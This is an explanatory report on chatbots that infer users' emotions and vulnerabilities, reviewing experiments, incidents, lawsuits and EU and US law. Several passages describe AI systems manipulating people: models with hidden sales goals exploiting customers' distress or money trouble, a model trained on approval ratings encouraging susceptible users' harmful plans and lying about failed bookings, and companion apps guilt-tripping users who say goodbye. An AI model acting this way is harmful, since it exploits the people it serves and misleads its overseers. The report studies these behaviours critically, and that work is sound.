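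Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. It rose to 11.6 for distress and 15.8 for money trouble when the prompt offered the model points for success and told it to think about what the customer feared. The rate was no different when the customer had nobody to talk to, but when models exploited this isolation, their most common tactic was to offer themselves as someone the customer could rely on.

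OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini pushed the goal in 66.9% of replies under a plain instruction, while the company's much newer GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% under any instruction. This difference is encouraging, but newer models are not always safer. The newest Gemini model in the test had some of the highest targeting, at 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money.

These customers were invented, stated their feelings in one plain sentence and never replied, so the experiment shows what models will say but not whether it would sway a real customer. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of real people by Sabour and others, in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

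### Training that rewards approval

A model can also learn to exploit people without being told to, if its training rewards whatever users approve of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models, now old, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

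Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful plans while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Being rare didn't protect these users, because the model could tell the two groups apart and please both. Giving harmful replies to everyone would have annoyed the other 98%.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop it, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model worked better in some scenarios but backfired in one where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings. After filtering, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

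All of this happened with simulated users whose bad judgement the researchers had written in, but a milder version happened in a real product the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It released the update because automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model, although some expert testers felt something was off. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

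OpenAI did not report that the model treated susceptible users differently, though it had seen cases in which stored memories made the flattery worse. The episode confirms that ratings can teach a model to please people in ways that harm them, but it does not show that a deployed model has learned to pick out the 2%.

Competition among developers may not correct the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. After talking to a flattering model, people were more convinced they were right in a quarrel and less willing to resolve it. They also trusted that model more, which gives its developer a reason to keep the flattery.

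### Mirroring the user's mood

A chatbot that mirrors its user adopts their tone and accepts their view of events. This can comfort someone who is sad, but when someone is furious at their sister or convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, it confirms the belief behind the feeling. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, describes reported cases in which frightened users said they were unsure what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation without suggesting ordinary explanations.

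Bayes' theorem shows how a chatbot's agreement can convince even a sensible person of a false idea. Suppose someone gives a strange idea a 10% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot agrees with true ideas twice as often as with false ones. Five agreements multiply the odds by 2⁵, from 1:9 to 32:9, which raises the probability to 78%. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its replies contained no information about whether the idea is true. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites a more general proof by Chandra and others that a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion this way, even if the chatbot makes no factual errors or the user has been warned.

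Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmer models gave wrong answers about 7.6 percentage points more often than the originals, and about 11 points more often when the user had stated a mistaken belief. Recognising a chatbot's flattery doesn't fully protect people from it. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for emotional support, some participants felt drawn in by the flattery even though they could describe exactly how it worked.

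### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something by leaving.

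| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat and only the apps' replies were real, although the paper's summary calls these "real farewells". The figures also don't prove that the companies designed the tactics. On several apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters picked at random, and some of those may be clingy because their creators wanted them to be. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to show that its business model is the reason.

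To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a randomly selected message. Another 1,137 people read the same manipulative messages, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
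|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline increase of up to 14 times refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold, from a very low baseline. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or annoyance, and there was no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative message, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite.

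The companions in this experiment only had to detect that a user was saying goodbye, and didn't need a profile of that user. Everyone in a given group got the same sentence, and in a further experiment the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

### Gloomy fundraisers and hidden agendas

An app that can change someone's mood might not have to wait until they are easy to persuade. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested eight chatbots that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each chatbot sounded either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people talked to one for three minutes and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

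The eight chatbots did not differ significantly in how much they raised. The pessimistic ones raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained about 1% of the variation. The pessimistic chatbots also left people in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and competent. Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language could be used to exploit people by triggering negative feelings that make them comply.

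Their own data fit that explanation poorly. People gave about €0.52 more for each additional point on the mood scale, and pessimistic chatbots lowered mood by 1.85 points. If mood drove the donations, the pessimistic chatbots should have reduced them by almost €1 per person. Gloomy talk about dying animals may instead have made the cause seem more urgent. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a chatbot can lower people's mood than that a lower mood makes them donate.

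In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain talk to GPT-4o for advice on everyday problems such as loneliness, investing and overwork. In most groups, the chatbot had a hidden aim. Some aims were harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on the chatbot or selling paid mental health tools, and others were benevolent, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

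Giving the chatbot a harmful aim doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. If 30% of people would otherwise have done so, doubling the odds would raise the share to about 46%. Beliefs changed by nearly 16 points on average, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked to a neutral chatbot. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only straight after the chat, so it isn't known how long the changes lasted. They also told every version of the chatbot, including the neutral ones, to attune itself to the user's emotional state, so the experiment can't show how much that attention added to the harm.

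Manipulative wording was a poor predictor of how far people's beliefs moved. Of nine automatic ratings of the conversations, only a general persuasiveness score was significantly related to the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with 10,101 participants on health, finance and public policy in Britain, India and the United States. There too, according to Jiang and colleagues, how often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

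### Documented harm and the lawsuits

Much of the evidence of harm comes from users themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people compared their need for ChatGPT's approval to an addiction, and users thought that isolated or mentally unwell people were most at risk. One user with anxiety described asking for statistics about illnesses, which worsen the anxiety, and getting them without question. The chatbot failed to detect the user's distress or respond to it, but nobody gained from this failure. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work which found that companion apps' replies to users in a mental health crisis were also often inadequate and sometimes potentially harmful.

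The best-known lawsuits concern teenagers who died by suicide. A Florida mother sued Character.ai in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead, without ruling on whether the claims were true. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

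In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since the conversation lasted months. The parents also allege that OpenAI's own software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If so, the company failed to use the information it had about his distress, which is different from missing the distress or profiting from it.

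In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.ai, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders to gather information, without accusing any of the companies of breaking the law.

The families' claims are allegations. Proving that a company deliberately exploited someone's distress would require evidence beyond a transcript, showing that the company had instructed the model to do so or had kept rewarding the behaviour after learning of its effects. In its account of the 2025 update, OpenAI describes training a model to please people and missing the consequences, which may be negligent but is different from deliberately targeting vulnerable people.

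### Detection that protects

A chatbot that could not detect distress would be more dangerous than one that could, because it would answer a question about medicine doses in the same way for a nurse and for someone in crisis. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier research that companion chatbots can also make people less lonely, partly because people feel heard. Even a sales assistant can use what customers disclose to help them. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to sell seat selection on a flight but advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it.

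Because serious crises are rare, even a fairly accurate detector meant to protect users can flag mostly people who are not at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among ten million users, that is 15,000 people. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 113,000 people, of whom 12% would be at risk. That is accurate enough for showing a helpline number, since a false alarm only briefly irritates the user, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police or telling an employer.

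Age prediction is attribute inference used for protection. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, using signals such as users' active hours, patterns of use and stated age. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual role play. An adult misclassified as a teenager can lift the limits by proving their age, for example with a selfie, but this means handing over more personal data. The system gives no extra protection to teenagers it misclassifies as adults.

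### Telling support from exploitation

Supportive and exploitative replies often use the same words, so kind wording doesn't show that a reply is harmless. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect exploitative replies to customers and found that the programs missed more of them when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because comforting and manipulative sentences both mention the customer's trouble. The researchers also replaced the customer's statement with its opposite while keeping the reply the same. In the 4,226 cases where this changed whether the reply was exploitative, a program given only the reply did no better than chance.

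A more useful question is whose goal the adaptation serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that influence can be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows an informed refusal. The airline assistant fails this test. Being short of money is a reason to take the $420 refund, but the assistant presented it as a reason to accept $150. An assistant may properly change its tone, and sometimes its advice, when a user is distressed, but it shouldn't make the business's preferred option look better than it is.

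A second question is whether the user would accept the adaptation if someone explained it. The tired parent would presumably be glad to learn that the chatbot kept its answer short because they sounded exhausted, but they would object if it had offered them a loan for the same reason. The question also applies when a model picked up the behavior in training and no one at the company intended it.

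However, the answer depends on when the person is asked. Someone in the middle of a delusion may welcome agreement, and someone who is upset may want encouragement to send an angry email. The answer that counts is the one they would give once the state had passed. Secret influence that benefits the user is harder to judge. Some of the chatbots in the *Hidden Puppet Master* experiment secretly steered people towards healthier habits, and a user might be grateful for the result but still resent the secrecy.

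Companies cannot rely on complaints to identify manipulative tactics. The AI companion's "one more thing" message kept people longest. People rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. A company that tracked only cancellations and reviews would therefore see no reason to remove the message.

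## Consent and the law on inferred information

People can't complain about an inference they don't know about. If they find out, the company can reply that they accepted its privacy policy and typed the words themselves. That reply assumes that people who agree to share their words also agree to whatever a reader can infer from them.

### What people agree to when they share words

The consent argument is that people who share their writing have not agreed to everything a model can infer from it. Similarly, a patient who gives blood for a cholesterol test has not agreed to a test for Huntington's disease, although the same sample could be used for both. People can't foresee what a model will infer from their words or inspect the inferences afterwards. They may have written the text for someone else and never dealt with the profiler.

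Even if this argument is right, it shows only that agreeing to share words does not justify the inferences drawn from them, not that every inference needs consent. A shop assistant who talks faster because a customer looks hurried has inferred something without permission, and most customers wouldn't mind. A profiler who lacks consent needs some other justification, and a harmless purpose may be enough.

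### Whether people can foresee the inferences

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people predict what a model could infer from a person's writing. They chose 32 short comments from SynthPAI, the collection of comments attributed to invented people, each meant to reveal one of eight traits. Each of 240 Americans read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Either of the top two ratings for the right trait counted as correct, so random ratings would be correct 40% of the time.

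The participants were correct 48% of the time. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% identified all four traits, compared with the 2.6% expected from guessing (0.4⁴), and 14% missed all four, about the same as the 13% expected from guessing (0.6⁴). The researchers found no link between people's scores and how often they used chatbots.

A second score also gave credit for ruling out the other seven traits. The participants averaged 0.58, which the paper compares with 0.40 for random ratings. This comparison is too generous, because the middle rating always counted as wrong. Someone who marked every trait "unlikely" without reading the comments would have scored 0.50.

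Some of the participants' answers that were marked wrong may have been right. In one comment, a fictional taxi driver writes that turning 30 was fine and that people respected the driver more for driving them around. The correct answer was occupation, so participants who thought the comment revealed the writer's age lost credit. Participants named age more often than any other trait for the occupation comments, which the researchers found hard to explain.

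The experiment supports the claim that people can't foresee what AI will infer from their writing. Participants often expected inferences that the researchers had ruled out and missed the intended one, so the results don't show that people simply underestimate AI. A general warning that AI can infer a lot would therefore not help them decide whether to send a particular message.

Wang and colleagues then revealed the trait and asked the participants to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time with a similar instruction. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information, succeeded 24% of the time when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer words, counting only the comments in which it found something to remove.

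Rewrites often failed because they kept the clue. One participant reworded most of the taxi driver's text but still mentioned giving people rides. ChatGPT replaced Munich's Residenz with "a famous palace" but kept the ghost of an executed monarch, and the model could still work out the city. A participant's version, which mentioned an executed man at a local ghost story spot, hid the city.

Paraphrasing was the most common strategy in a sample of 124 rewrites, and the least successful:

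| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting the clue | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The researchers chose this sample to have similar numbers of successes and failures, so the success rates are higher than they would be across all the rewrites. The ambiguity figure also comes from only about 14 rewrites. The gap between paraphrasing and the other strategies is more informative than the exact percentages.

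Outside an experiment, nobody tells writers which trait to hide, which makes hiding it harder. But people may take more care to hide their own secrets than an invented stranger's. Some people would presumably consent to inferences about them if a company asked clearly, since 28% of the participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw.

### Inspecting a profile, and writing for someone else

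People can inspect only some of the inferences that AI systems make about them. ChatGPT users, for example, can see some of the information it has saved about them, but not any inferences it didn't save.

Consent is hardest to claim when people are profiled from text they wrote for someone else. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had posted in public, but for other members to read. Private messages are a harder case. Suppose a woman messages a friend that she is drinking too much, and the friend pastes the message into a chatbot to ask how to help. The chatbot company now has evidence about the health of someone who may never have used its product.

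Requiring the woman's consent would protect her, but it would also stop people from seeking advice about anyone in their lives. A better rule would let the chatbot answer the friend but forbid the company to use the message to build a profile of the woman, whether or not she has consented.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, one of the three philosophers who defined manipulation as hidden influence, argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Her later version of the theory describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and the conditions under which it moves. Changing one of these can violate someone's privacy. A patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not a mattress company.

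This may be why participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study minded the same inference more when advertisers used it.

One objection is that inference is not an information flow, because the mattress company works out a diagnosis from messages the customer sent willingly rather than receiving one. Nissenbaum's later work addresses this by treating inferred facts as a different type of information from the data behind them. On that view, the company has acquired health information under conditions that applied only to questions about mattresses.

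Which norms apply to a chatbot is also unclear. Someone might use it as a doctor, a secretary and a friend within an hour, and people have had only a few years to form expectations about it. If companies profile users for long enough, people may come to expect profiling, which would make it the norm. Nissenbaum argues that a practice must also serve the values and purposes of its setting, so it isn't justified just because people expect it. But people disagree about what a companion chatbot is for, and her theory can't resolve that disagreement. The theory is more useful for explaining why selling a patient's secrets is wrong than for setting rules for a new product.

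### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects the data people hand over better than the conclusions companies draw from it. They propose a legal right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

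A lender that judged applicants' honesty from their punctuation would probably fail on all three counts. The right would also require justification from the lender, which knows how its system works, rather than from applicants, who may not know the system exists.

Accuracy is an awkward test because an accurate guess about someone's sexual orientation can do more harm than a random one. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two requirements are meant to deal with this, but someone has to decide what is acceptable, and companies and regulators will often disagree. Proving accuracy may also require a company to collect more sensitive data, since it can't measure how well it detects depression without knowing who is depressed.

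The proposal is also difficult to apply to language models, because a model may make dozens of small inferences in one reply and no company could justify each of them in advance. It is most practical when a company asks the model to infer a particular trait, stores the inference or bases a decision on it.

### When a guess counts as personal data in the EU

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including opinions. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A company's note that a customer is "probably depressed" is therefore personal data if the company can link it to that customer, even if the note is wrong.

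A text counts as anonymous only if no one could identify the writer by means they are reasonably likely to use, so a text can lose that status as technology improves. When an AI agent can attempt to name a forum user for a few dollars, it becomes harder to argue that inferences about that user are anonymous.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin, sex life and sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies. For a business that wants to profile its customers, the most relevant exception is explicit consent.

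The leading case on whether inferred information counts as special category data is C-184/20, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 1 August 2022. A Lithuanian law required an ethics commission to publish officials' declarations of private interests online, including their partners' names. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data*, the Court had to decide whether a partner's name was special category data because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it, even if wrongly. The Court ruled that it was. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the ruling covers any personal data that can indirectly reveal a sensitive fact.

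In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court went further and ruled that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* points out that a company can't avoid these rules just by deleting the sensitive columns from a database. It also has to check whether its system uses proxies for them.

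Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It might apply to someone who announces on a public profile that they are bisexual, but would hardly apply to someone whose writing only suggests depression. But in case C-446/21, the Court ruled that Max Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. Chrysostomides' *Data protection judgment in Case C-446/21 Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* quotes a second part of the judgment, which bars social networks from using all the personal data they obtain for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data.

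The broad reading could make nearly every chat special category data, because a good enough model can find a hint about health or religion in almost any long conversation. Britain's ICO has taken a narrower approach under the UK's version of the law, considering whether a company is drawing the inference deliberately. This test is easier to apply, but it would not cover a model that learned to respond to signs of depression without anyone intending it.

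### Profiling, access and correction

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, finances, interests or behaviour. It does not ban profiling, but people can object to it. If a company profiles someone for direct marketing, it has to stop when they object, whatever its own interests are.

Article 22 sets stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. In case C-634/21, the subject of Noguera's *Introductory Note*, the Court ruled that producing a score that predicts whether someone will repay a debt can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A firm that sold reliability scores based on people's writing could therefore be responsible under Article 22, even if its clients made the final choice.

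Advertising seldom has effects that serious, but official European guidance on profiling recognizes that it can when it uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. One example it gives is repeatedly showing ads for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, including stored inferences, and have mistakes corrected. If a chatbot has wrongly recorded that an aunt has a child, the correction is simple. A recorded 71% chance of coeliac disease is harder to correct, because it may be exactly what the company's system calculated. The person can supply a negative test result, but there is no "correct" percentage to replace the old one. The right to take data to another company is narrower and covers only data the person provided.

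All these rights are of little use against a guess that leaves no record. The GDPR also doesn't cover purely personal activities, so it may not apply to someone who privately runs a former partner's posts through a chatbot, although stalking laws might.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. An earlier leaked draft would have reversed C-184/20. According to PYMNTS, the draft limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact and excluded facts worked out by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. This would have removed the extra protection from most of the inferences described here.

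The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones. If one phone regularly visits a clinic at lunchtime, the company could infer that the employee is ill and record this for use in promotion decisions. The leaked draft would have removed the special protection for that inference.

Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, told reporters she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

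The EU's member states agreed their own version of the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. They also want to let developers use sensitive data to train AI, with new safeguards. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, says companies could cite their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without consent, though people could object.

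Schrems's campaign group noyb considers this far more dangerous. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old posts. This may be right about ordinary data, since the phrase is very broad. But legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions for special category data, so a company that wanted to infer whether a customer has depression would still need one of those exceptions.

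None of this is law yet. The European Parliament is expected to agree its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the member states. For now, C-184/20 applies in full.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also substantially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

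*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains how the Commission interprets these conditions. It lists tailored messages based on personal data as an example of manipulation if they lead to significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system that learned to manipulate from human feedback can break the law, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist. It is therefore broader than Susser and colleagues' account, under which manipulation has to be hidden and intentional.

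Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. The Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Even if a chatbot that secretly promotes sponsored books uses a banned technique, getting the wrong e-book is not a significant harm. The airline customer who took a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund is a closer case. Losing $270 is probably not significant for most people, but it might be for someone who then can't pay the rent.

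Article 5(1)(b) also leaves out many weaknesses that a profile could reveal. Loneliness and grievances don't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience them, though exploiting them might still break Article 5(1)(a). Temporary unemployment and serious debt can count. The Commission's examples include an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to desperate people in poor postcodes. The ban might therefore cover the expensive loan because of the tired parent's debts, but not because of their lack of sleep.

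The Commission distinguishes all this from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to judge. A shop may analyse customers' emotions to improve its service if the customers know. Secretly detecting when someone is most likely to pay a higher price is manipulation, although the ban applies only if there is significant harm. The bans have survived a revision of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes Parliament approved in June 2026 kept the law's main provisions and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

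### Whether the emotion-recognition rules cover text

The AI Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Freshfields explains that the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text among the practices the ban doesn't cover, so it wouldn't stop an employer from using software to check staff emails for signs of anger.

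Biometric data come from measuring physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The Commission counts the way someone types as biometric, but not the text they produce. A program that infers sadness from the pauses between keystrokes would therefore fall under the ban, but one that infers it from the words of the same email would not. Similarly, a voice assistant uses biometric data if it analyses the speaker's tone, but not if it processes only a transcript.

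The Commission's treatment of text makes it hard to argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic too, even though models can identify people by it. The same definition applies to the Act's duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, so a shop that infers moods only from chat messages doesn't have that duty.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can avoid the Act's bans and still break the GDPR. For example, an employer who inferred depression from staff emails would be processing health data, and could hardly rely on consent from staff who feared for their jobs.

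### California and other US states

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or abilities, among other things. In March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded in a formal opinion that people can ask to see inferences a business has generated itself, even those based on public information.

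Californians can also ask a business to correct wrong information and to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data. But the right to delete covers only what the business collected from the person, which seems to exclude the business's own inferences. California law mostly lets companies act until someone objects, whereas the GDPR requires explicit consent before a company infers a health condition for marketing. California's new rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover areas such as lending and employment but exclude advertising.

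Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stricter. Its definition of health data covers facts that a company infers from other information, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a product or service the person requested, and people can sue if a company breaks the law.

Laws on companion chatbots deal with other risks. New York's took effect in November 2025 and requires companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's followed in January 2026. It requires such a notice if a reasonable person could be misled, and adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both states require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, so operators effectively have to detect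 some distress. Neither law covers bots that businesses use only for customer service.

A 2025 Utah law comes closest to regulating tailored sales pitches. It bars companies that offer mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose which products to advertise to them or to customise how the advertisement appears. The law would not cover a shop's chatbot unless it seemed to offer something like therapy.

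Regulators have also applied more general laws to sensitive data:

| Company | What the regulator alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp, an online therapy service | It shared health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private | $7.8 million settlement with the FTC in 2023 |
| Gravy Analytics, a data broker | It sold inferences about people's health, politics and religion based on their locations | FTC order, finalised in January 2025 |
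| Healthline, a health website | It shared the titles of articles that suggested a reader had a particular illness | $1.55 million settlement with California in 2025 |

None of these cases involved a chatbot that inferred a trait from writing style. But the Gravy and Healthline cases show that American regulators will act over health information inferred from someone's data, even if the person never stated it. The lawsuits over emotional harm from chatbots rely mainly on other grounds, such as negligence and defective design.

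### A chatbot that infers depression

Suppose a shop's chatbot sells a sleep app. A logged-in customer writes short, flat sentences, uses "I" a lot and never jokes. The chatbot infers from this that the customer is depressed. It stops mentioning the free trial and presents the €300 annual plan as something that might finally make them feel like themselves again. The customer has accepted a policy that lets the shop use chats "to personalise your experience".

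| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GDPR on health data | Unlawful, because accepting the policy is not explicit consent to inferring an illness |
| GDPR on direct marketing | The customer can make the shop stop profiling them, if they find out about it |
| AI Act on manipulation | The technique may qualify, but losing €300 is probably not significant harm |
| AI Act on vulnerability | Long-term depression can count as a disability, but the harm is probably still too small |
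| AI Act on emotion recognition | Doesn't apply, because the model used only text and the customer is not at work or in education |
| California's privacy law | The customer can ask to see the inference if it is part of a profile, and can limit its use |
| Washington's health data law | Unlawful without consent, because the app doesn't require the inference |
| New York's and California's companion laws | Don't apply to a bot used only for customer service |

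EU consumer law may also apply. It bans aggressive selling, which can include exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. The harm need not be significant, but the trader must know about the misfortune. This knowledge is easy to prove if the shop set up the model to detect depression, and much harder if the model learned the tactic from sales data. The AI Act doesn't require intent, but it requires significant harm. A shop whose model learned to take €300 from each depressed customer could therefore escape both rules, although hiding the free trial might still count as misleading.

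The GDPR is the strongest European rule in this case because it requires neither intent nor significant harm. It would apply even if the customer were just tired and the model's inference were wrong. Its weakness is that someone has to discover the inference, and the shop may have kept only records of an ordinary chat and a sale.

The shop could make the practice lawful under the GDPR's health rules by getting valid consent. It would have to tell customers that it wants to guess from their writing whether they are depressed and use the answer to sell them things. It would also have to let them refuse, and most people probably would.

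## Defences for writers, platforms and developers

The shop's customer can use their legal rights over the guess about their depression only if they find out about it. Technical defences can work earlier, before anyone makes or uses the guess, but each interrupts only part of the process. Disguising a person's writing style doesn't hide their job if they write about it. With a chatbot's memory turned off, the model can still base its replies on what it infers during the current conversation.

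### Why removing names is not enough

The usual software for anonymising text looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and replaces them with labels or asterisks. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that this software misses. Someone recalls walking over to watch the "left shark thing" live after their final exams, without naming a place. The left shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

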